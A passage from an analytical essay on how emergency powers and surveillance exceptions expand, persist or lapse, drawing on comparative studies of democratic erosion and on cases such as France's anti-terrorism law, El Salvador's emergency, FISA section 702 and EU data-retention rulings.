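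Lincoln compared his suspension of habeas corpus to an emetic, which a sick man takes without acquiring a taste for it. As Ignatieff says, Lincoln was right in the short term, because habeas corpus returned after the war and the judges in *Milligan* condemned what he had done. But government lawyers cited his military commissions in 1942 to justify trying German saboteurs, and the Bush administration relied on the same precedent after 2001. The precedent outlasted the power itself, which is easy to miss when checking only whether a law is still in force.

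### Comparing countries

Historical examples can support either side, so political scientists have turned to larger samples. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their first draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured erosion using V-Dem, a research project in Sweden that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' institutions. The ratings showed 54 cases in which democracy had substantially declined or broken down. Lührmann and Rooney matched these with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other things that affect democracies, such as wealth and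 inequality. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the declines that overlapped with an emergency. That number is hard to interpret without the rate for declines that involved no emergency.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to erode in a normal year, it has a 3.5% chance in an emergency year. At those rates, most emergencies would pass without serious damage, but the risk adds up for a country that declares one after another.

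It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause the damage. A leader who means to dismantle a democracy has an obvious reason to declare an emergency, and statistical controls for wealth and inequality don't measure a leader's intentions. Suppose emergencies do no harm, and leaders who want to dismantle democracy govern for 100 of 1,000 democratic years. Erosion begins in 12% of their years and 1% of other leaders' years, whether or not there is an emergency. They declare emergencies in 25% of their years, and other leaders do so in 10%. Erosion would then begin in about 3.4% of years with an emergency and 1.9% of years without one, even though emergencies caused none of it.

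| Leaders | Emergency years | Erosion begins | Other years | Erosion begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to dismantle democracy | 25 | 3.0 | 75 | 9.0 |
| Do not | 90 | 0.9 | 810 | 8.1 |
| All | 115 | 3.9 (3.4%) | 885 | 17.1 (1.9%) |

Democratic erosion is about 75% more likely in emergency years, but the kind of leader who declares emergencies could account for the entire increase, even if the emergencies themselves have no effect. Lührmann and Rooney recognized this problem, and in their first draft they compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

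Emergencies that leaders cannot arrange help separate the effects of emergency powers from the motives of the leaders who use them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, such as unrest, were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. If emergency powers were enough to corrupt a government, decline should also have followed natural disasters. This suggests that motives matter, but it is not conclusive. Unrest itself can damage a democracy, and powers to rebuild roads are less useful against the opposition than powers to ban meetings. Peltz also found less abuse where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

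Leaders may also help create the crisis. In his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney examined 147 constitutions of democracies since 1816 and found that stronger emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment international conflict. Countries that expect conflict may write stronger powers into their constitutions, so he used only the differences in power that he could attribute to how specific a constitution is. His result assumes that a specific constitution doesn't affect conflict in some other way, which is debatable. If he is right, an exception may increase the number of emergencies as well as the power available in each.

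The most direct evidence on whether emergency powers recede is *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), which measures how long countries took to regain their earlier civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, but others took very long, and some may never recover in practice. An exception therefore doesn't always grow, but people can't assume that it will shrink again. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more additional power. Those countries may differ in other ways, but the finding fits common sense, since a government with more to lose from the end of an emergency has more reason to delay it.

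Written limits help only when governments obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 declared emergencies (about 13%) unconstitutional because the government broke the rules for declaring, using or ending them. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may only be because more requirements give governments more rules to break, but it is a reason for caution about Ackerman's plan, which adds a new hurdle every two months.

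Any count of declared emergencies will also miss some. In November 2014 Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the emergency in three states where the army was fighting Boko Haram, and the Senate did not act on the request. The emergency formally ended, but Binder and colleagues report that this had little or no effect on what soldiers did there daily. Russia fought the Second Chechen War without declaring a state of emergency. Turkey's government issued 32 emergency decrees between 2016 and 2018, dismissed 125,678 people from public service and closed more than 4,000 institutions, including schools, charities and newspapers. The decrees also made about 1,000 permanent changes to ordinary laws, which didn't lapse when the emergency ended in July 2018.

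In a 2026 comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* reports that emergencies sped up the decline of democracy in all five, though it is more cautious about South Korea. Governments sometimes declared formal emergencies, sometimes used ordinary powers that amounted to the same thing, and sometimes merely described a measure as urgent. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government declared emergencies over migration, then the pandemic, then the war in Ukraine, and used them for matters unrelated to any of these.

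The researchers chose the five countries because all were stable democracies that later declined. The study can show how emergencies help a government dismantle democracy, but not how often they do, because it leaves out countries where democracy survived an emergency. Even among the five, some changes were reversed. During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government had the constitution amended to stop courts from reviewing emergency declarations. She then lost an election, and her successors reversed the amendment and made national emergencies harder to declare. Narendra Modi's government still used emergency rule in Jammu and Kashmir as a step towards ending the state's autonomy in 2019.

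### Powers that stayed

France kept emergency powers by moving them into ordinary law. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency. Parliament extended it repeatedly until 1 November 2017, when a new anti-terrorism law replaced it. The Transnational Institute, a research organisation in Amsterdam, concluded that temporary restrictions had in effect become permanent.

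This is broadly right, though the 2017 law narrowed the powers. During the emergency, officials could confine a suspect to his home for up to twelve hours a day and order house searches without a judge's approval. Under the 2017 law, they could confine him only to an area at least as large as his municipality, and they needed a judge's approval for a search. Parliament also set the main powers to expire at the end of 2020, but it extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. They are still in force. Each vote required only an ordinary majority, and the people most likely to face a search were few and unpopular.

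In El Salvador the state of emergency itself has continued. After gangs murdered 87 people over three days in March 2022, the legislature suspended several rights for thirty days. It then renewed the suspension month after month, and police arrested more than 80,000 people. The emergency was still in force in January 2026, according to Tobin's *The Hemisphere of Exceptions* (2026). Tobin writes that the policy has cut murders dramatically, and that human rights groups have documented widespread abuses.

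The success of El Salvador's state of emergency makes it hard to end. The government can cite a rise in murders as evidence that it needs the powers, and a fall as evidence that they are working. Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities, which reaches 80%, would not prevent renewal, because President Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024. Tobin finds that emergency powers also appeal to other governments in the region, which increasingly use them to manage lasting problems such as organised crime. A country can become used to emergency rule and still be a democracy. Jamaica has declared emergencies in the same districts year after year, under different governments, while its elections and courts have continued to function.

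The US national emergency that President Carter declared in 1979, when he froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, is still in force. Presidents of both parties have renewed it every year. Dozens of others are in force, mostly to impose sanctions on foreigners, so few Americans notice them. But the declarations also make other powers available. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund.

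Congress had meant to prevent this kind of permanence. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally end one by a vote of both houses. A Supreme Court decision in 1983 cast doubt on such votes, and Congress changed the law so that the president could veto them. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, with 59 of the 100 senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. This is the same ratchet as in the voting example, because a president can declare and renew an emergency alone, but ending it against his will takes two-thirds of both houses.

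President Biden ended the border emergency in 2021, and Trump declared a new one when he returned to office in January 2025. He also used emergency declarations to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency statute he had relied on does not authorise tariffs. The ruling supports the strict view, because the judges enforced the statute's limits while the president still insisted there was an emergency.

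### Powers that lapsed

The pandemic produced the largest set of emergencies on record. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency. The month before, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged in *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries faced a high risk of democratic decline as a result and 47 faced none. They gave governments worse ratings for, among other things, restricting the media or taking new powers without a time limit or oversight.

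In many democracies, pandemic emergency powers ended. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act had expired by March 2022, two years after it passed. France ended its special health regime that summer, and Congress and President Biden ended the American national emergency in April 2023. But Binder and colleagues report that in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Romania, the pandemic gave emergency powers or military officials a more lasting role in government.

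Cole's argument helps explain why France gave up its lockdown powers but kept its anti-terrorism powers. Lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, including ministers' own voters, and most people wanted them to end. House searches and confinement orders affect a few suspects, many of them Muslims. If this difference is the main reason, a power that burdens the majority is fairly safe to grant for a limited time, while one that burdens a minority needs an expiry date that the majority cannot easily postpone. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because pandemics also fade visibly, whereas nobody can announce that terrorism is over.

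South Korea ended emergency rule within hours. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Staff barricaded the doors, crowds gathered outside, and some members climbed the fence to get in. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, of the Assembly's 300, voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

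The rule mattered because he had no veto like the American president's. But it would have been useless if the soldiers had kept the members out, and the Israel Democracy Institute partly credits hesitation within the security forces. Many Koreans also remembered the martial law of 1980, when troops killed civilians in the city of Gwangju.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Few leaders have been punished so severely for declaring an emergency, and any future Korean president considering one will know this. The Israel Democracy Institute still thought it too early to judge the full consequences. South Korean presidents of different parties had been expanding their authority since 2013, mostly through decrees and broad readings of their powers, which are harder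 to stop in one night than a deployment of soldiers to parliament.

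## Surveillance law: limits, exceptions and what became of them

South Koreans could see the soldiers arriving at their parliament, but people seldom know that officials are reading their e-mails or storing a list of their phone calls, so an exception to a surveillance law can widen for years before anyone outside the government notices. Hardly anyone wants to ban surveillance completely, unlike torture, because detectives have to be able to follow a suspected kidnapper.

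### Whether some surveillance is always wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether some surveillance is wrong whatever it achieves, or only when it is disproportionate. The philosopher Kenneth Himma took the second view in a 2007 essay. He argued that when the threats to privacy and security are comparable, security matters more. A woman can live reasonably well after strangers have read her letters, but being murdered would deprive her of everything, including her privacy.

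The word "comparable" matters here because a surveillance law usually imposes a definite loss of privacy on millions of people in return for a slightly lower risk of death for each. Someone can agree with Himma that life matters more than privacy and still think this is a bad trade, just as people who value their lives more than their time still drive faster than walking pace.

The Danish philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen also weighs good against harm. In a 2020 article he set out a proportionality test for surveillance, then argued that it may be unnecessary. If officials must choose the option with the best balance of good and harm, and can choose to do nothing, they will already reject surveillance that does more harm than good.

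Thomsen argues that an emergency changes the facts but not the standard. If thousands of people are dying every week in an epidemic, tracking people's phones may save enough lives to justify the intrusion. Once the epidemic is over, tracking no longer meets the same standard. The government never needed an exception, so it has none to repeal. This is attractive in theory, but it depends on officials weighing the benefits against the intrusion again when the danger fades. A formal derogation at least gives critics a declared emergency to challenge, and a sunset clause sets a date on which the power expires.

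People who think of privacy as a right want a limit on surveillance that doesn't depend on weighing harms against benefits. The most familiar limit is that the state may not spy on a person without specific grounds for suspecting him. Few of them treat this rule as absolute, since a wiretap on a suspect also records his innocent mother when she calls, but they don't think a small net benefit is enough to override it.

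German law contains an absolute limit. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that let police bug homes, and held that no public interest, however important, can justify intruding on the "core area" of private life. If officers hear a couple talking about their most intimate feelings, they must stop listening and delete the recording. In 2005 Germany's highest criminal court set aside a murder conviction because the trial judges had relied on a recording of the defendant talking to himself in a hospital room.

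The judges kept the ban absolute partly by defining it narrowly. Conversations about crimes generally fall outside the core, and those are the ones the police most want to hear. Still, the hospital case shows that the ban can protect a suspected murderer even when this makes a conviction harder. A rule of proportionality would probably not have protected the suspect.

### Small chances of enormous attacks

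Anyone who weighs the case for counterterrorism surveillance has to multiply a very large number of deaths by a very small, unknown probability. Suppose a government keeps the phone records of 300 million people to prevent an attack that would kill 100,000. The expected number of lives saved each year is 100,000 times the chance of such an attack that year, times the chance that the records would stop it.

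| Chance of an attack in a year | Chance that the records stop it | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |

Now suppose each person would pay ten cents a year to keep their records out of the government's hands. That comes to $30 million, or three lives if a life counts as $10 million. Then only the figures in the top row justify the programme. If an official assumes a million deaths instead of 100,000, those in the second row justify it too. Each of these figures is hard to disprove, so the result depends mostly on what the person doing the sum already fears.

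People also tend to neglect probability when an outcome frightens them. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned in a similar way that year. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, he said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected benefit of any countermeasure by a hundred.

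One remedy is to ask how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost. In 2011 John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in American spending on homeland security since 2001 would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The method doesn't settle what to think about nuclear bombs, but it makes officials state their assumptions.

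### The American warrant rule and its purpose

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee found that US intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected copies of millions of telegrams. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The act generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government. The judge had to find probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group.

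FISA restrained the intelligence agencies, but it was also an exception to the ordinary rule that detectives must show probable cause of a crime. A prosecutor with a weak case might therefore prefer the secret FISA court. To prevent this, the act required an official to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance, and courts took this to mean the primary purpose. In the 1990s the Justice Department also restricted contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors.

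These restrictions had drawbacks. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York wanted to help search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who was in the United States and would help hijack a plane on September 11. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that headquarters had misunderstood the rules, but complicated rules make such mistakes more likely.

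Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance rather than "the purpose". The FISA court tried to keep some of the separation between intelligence and prosecution. In 2002 its appeals court, in its first decision, ruled that the government could use FISA even when it mainly wanted to prosecute a spy or terrorist, as long as it had a realistic option besides prosecution.

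In this case, the reason for the exception also supported a broader one. If looser rules are justified because foreign agents are dangerous, it seems arbitrary to withdraw them when the best way to stop an agent is to put him in prison. The change was meant to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made it permanent, along with thirteen other temporary parts of the Patriot Act. The other half of the rule remained in place, so the government still had to show that its target was probably an agent of a foreign power and could not use FISA to wiretap an ordinary burglar.

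### Everyone's phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court to order the handover of "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, such as a suspect's hotel bills. From 2006 the court used it to order phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, showing who rang whom, when and for how long. The judges accepted that everyone's records were relevant because records of terrorists' calls were somewhere among them.

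Like the lawyers who redefined torture, the government had kept a limit in the statute but interpreted a word so that it limited very little. President Bush had authorised the NSA to collect these records in October 2001 without asking the court, and the court later approved what the agency was already doing. Officials had broken the rule before anyone gave them an exception, so this doesn't fit a simple slope in which one legal exception leads to the next. Secrecy mattered more, because voters could not object to an interpretation they had never heard of, and no opposing lawyer was there to tell the judges how strange it was.

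In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders. An independent federal privacy board then studied the programme and found no terrorism investigation in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was due to expire on 1 June, and the government wanted to keep the rest of it, which gave opponents of bulk collection unusual bargaining power. Congress let the section lapse for a day, then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection.

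Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those of a suspect and his contacts. In 2017 the agency had 40 targets but still received more than 500 million records, counting duplicates. It also received records it had no right to, and in 2018 it began deleting all the records it had collected under the replacement since 2015. The privacy board later found that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The NSA stopped using the power in 2019, and it expired in March 2020.

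The rest of the expanded section 215 expired on the same day, but it is still in use. The government may go on using the expired version for investigations or offences that began before 15 March 2020, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In 2025 the court issued three such orders. They had three targets but produced 268,369 phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers, up from 63,260 the year before. The number of orders is tiny and will presumably reach zero as old cases close, but a sunset clause that exempts existing investigations may take many years to end a power completely.

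### Searching for Americans in foreigners' messages

By the 2000s much of the world's e-mail passed through American companies, so FISA could require an individual court order to read messages between two foreigners abroad. In 2008 Congress added section 702, which removed this requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general rules for choosing targets, and the FISA court reviews the rules once a year but does not approve individual targets. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

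Congress also widened the permitted subjects of surveillance in 2024, when it added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the FISA court refused the government's first application to collect such intelligence under section 702, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information well enough. The refusal limited only how the agencies could use the new power, and the court approved an amended application in April.

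Foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages. FBI agents can then search the collection for an American's name or e-mail address without a warrant. This follows the same mechanism as Volokh's example of the street cameras. A law requiring phone companies to hand over Americans' messages without a warrant would have met fierce opposition. Once the messages were in a database the government had built for another purpose, searching them cost almost nothing.

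The FBI used this power far beyond foreign intelligence. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who wants a warrant requirement, testified to Congress about baseless searches for protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a court order to look at the results of some searches in criminal investigations, but according to Goitein it never complied with that requirement.

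The official counts nevertheless fell sharply. They come from ODNI and from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, presents the change since 2022 as a 94% drop. The figures count distinct search terms rather than people, so an American with three e-mail addresses may be counted three times. One investigation of foreign hackers accounts for most of the rise in 2021, which makes the fall in 2022 look steeper than it was. Even so, the 2022 figure is 86% lower than the 2020 figure.

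Much of the early drop in searches followed two simple changes the FBI made in 2021. Its software stopped including section 702 data in every search by default, so agents had to choose to include it. The FBI also required agents to get a lawyer's approval before running a hundred or more searches at once. In April 2024 Congress required approval from a supervisor or lawyer for every search about an American, and the number of these searches fell by another 90%. If officials use a power more because it is easy to use, small added steps like these can reduce its use.

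Agents also seem to have become more careful. In an internal audit of searches from 2020 and early 2021, 82% met the legal standard, although the sample included other FISA data. In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers found that 99.3% of 9,089 recorded searches met it. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68 that did not. Some FBI employees worried that colleagues had become afraid to run useful searches, and had heard them talk of "FISA jail". None of the agents interviewed said they felt this fear, and nobody has studied how many threats the FBI missed.

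However, the recent counts are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI hadn't recorded uses of the filter as searches, so nobody had approved or audited them. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. According to press reports of a classified court opinion, cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI kept using a similar tool after shutting down the first, and the NSA and CIA also have such tools.

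The rise to 7,413 is about a third, but it is small compared with the earlier falls and may be smaller than the number of unrecorded searches, so it does not show that the old habits are returning. A filter applied to one target's contacts is unlikely to replace millions of searches, so the FBI has probably largely stopped the mass searches of 2020 and 2021. The figures do not show that all the remaining searches are justified.

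The 2024 law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for litigation, such as when prosecutors must find evidence that might help a defendant. Searches under the litigation exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the number depends on which cases are in court, and some of these searches protect the accused, so the rise may not mean that the exception is spreading. The FBI reported no searches under the exception for threats to life, which is the one most like the ticking-bomb case.

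According to Just Security, the lower numbers make a warrant rule easier to adopt. The government used to say that hundreds of thousands of applications would overwhelm the courts. Under most proposals, an agent could first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, which would remove the need for a warrant in 62% to 98% of cases. On the 2025 count, that leaves about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. A warrant amendment failed in the House by a single vote in 2024. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that a federal judge in New York accepted the constitutional argument for a warrant in December 2024, while the FISA court has rejected it.

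### A power that expired and continued

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and used the last two renewals to add restrictions on the FBI. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats turned against another extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June 2026, and section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day for the first time since 2008.

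Collection continued because the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Members of Congress say the FISA court approved a year of collection in March 2026, though the order is secret. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of that period. Phone and internet companies must still obey the government's directives, and the court can punish any that refuse.

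After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly prepare 350,000 applications, and many of its present targets would not qualify. The expiry therefore has a real effect, but nine months late. The delay prevents a sudden gap in intelligence but also weakens the opponents' position, because supporters of the programme can wait for a better moment to renew it.

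Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before then. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports acting early because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objects to using the defence bill at all. By late November Congress had not restored the law.

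The government's main argument for the programme is that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure shows that analysts use section 702 a great deal, but not how much they would lose if they needed individual orders for their most important targets, or a warrant to search for Americans. The sunset clause forces the government to keep making its case, but it also gives legislators leverage they can use for whatever worries them at the time. In June, Congress withheld the renewal largely because of who would be in charge.

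Six days before the lapse, two senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If a president can replace an expired statute with an executive order, a sunset clause limits only the surveillance that Congress and the court supervise.

### Europe's rulings on stored data

European judges began with a stricter rule than American judges did, and have allowed exceptions to part of it. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, a European Union directive required phone and internet companies to keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years. The data included who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. Police could ask for it when investigating serious crime.

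In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down. The judges accepted that it served a legitimate aim and did not destroy the essence of privacy, since companies did not store the content of communications. They found it disproportionate because it covered people with no connection to any crime and set no proper limits on who could see the data. In *Tele2* (2016) the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. A country could order companies to keep data on particular groups or places linked to serious crime, but not on the whole population.

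Governments objected that they could not know in advance whose data they would need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by a French digital-rights group, the court allowed some exceptions. A government facing a genuine and serious threat to national security could order general retention for a limited, renewable period. Companies could also keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, to help fight serious crime.

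| Ruling | Everyone's call and location data | Everyone's IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | EU directive struck down | EU directive struck down |
| *Tele2*, 2016 | Not for fighting crime | Not for fighting crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | Only for a serious threat to national security | For serious crime as well |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, April 2024 | No change | For any crime, with safeguards |

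The 2024 case concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share films and music illegally. The full court ruled that a country may require companies to keep IP addresses to fight crime in general, provided they store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can use them to build a picture of a person's life. The agency may usually match an address to a name without asking a judge. It needs independent approval before it does this a third time for the same person, because at that stage it may send the case to a prosecutor.

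This is a clear example of an exception expanding because the reason for it also applied to other cases. In 2020 the judges pointed out that an IP address may be the only clue to who committed a crime online. They had in mind crimes such as sharing images of child abuse, but the same is true of sharing a film illegally. Once they had accepted that reason, it was hard to defend limiting the exception to serious crime, and in four years it was extended from child abuse to copyright. The judges did add a safeguard, and an IP address reveals much less than a record of someone's movements, so a person can accept each step without having been tricked.

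The rule for call and location data withstood more pressure. Prosecutors had relied partly on phone location data to convict Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect serving a life sentence for murder. In 2022 several governments argued that a crime as grave as murder should be treated like a threat to national security. The court rejected that argument and added that police investigating crimes may not use data that companies keep for national security. Irish judges later upheld Dwyer's conviction anyway, because the rules on evidence let them admit the data.

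Governments have also kept the national-security exception in use by renewing it. In 2021 France ordered a year of general retention, citing a serious threat, and it renewed the order in the following years. The judges required a time limit but did not limit the number of renewals, and a government can nearly always find a serious threat to justify another one.

### A British council and a school place

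Britain answered the 2014 ruling with a new data-retention act, which Parliament passed in four days that July. To reassure critics, ministers agreed that it would expire at the end of 2016. This sunset clause gave Parliament time for a proper debate, and Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act before the old act expired. The new act is permanent and broader, as it also lets ministers require companies to keep records of the internet services that people connect to.

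The best-known British example of a surveillance power spreading is much smaller in scale. In early 2008 Poole council, on the south coast of England, suspected that a couple had lied about living in the catchment area of a popular primary school. For about three weeks an official secretly watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children, noting when they left the house and following their car. The family did live in the area. The council had authorised the surveillance itself under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which people generally associated with terrorism and organised crime.

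The act let public bodies watch people covertly to prevent or detect any crime. Councils already used covert surveillance against benefit cheats and illegal dumping, and before 2000 they had done so with hardly any rules. The exception Parliament passed was broad from the start, not a narrow one that later grew. It required no outside approval, and officials found it easy to use. Newspapers nevertheless treated the case as proof that anti-terrorism powers creep into ordinary life. If voters believed that the act was only for catching terrorists, they had misunderstood what their representatives voted for.

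Paton complained to the tribunal that hears cases about covert surveillance. In 2010 it ruled that the council had not acted for a proper purpose, that the surveillance was unnecessary, and that it had breached the family's right to privacy. Since November 2012 councils have needed a magistrate's approval for this kind of surveillance, and they may use it only for crimes that carry at least six months in prison, or for a few offences such as selling alcohol to children.

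The victims' position helps explain why the limit tightened faster here than it did for phone records. The council told Paton that officials had watched her, and she could take the matter to a tribunal. Millions of parents could imagine the same thing happening to them. Someone whose call records are in a database usually has no way to find out, and a foreigner whose e-mails the NSA collects has no vote in the United States.
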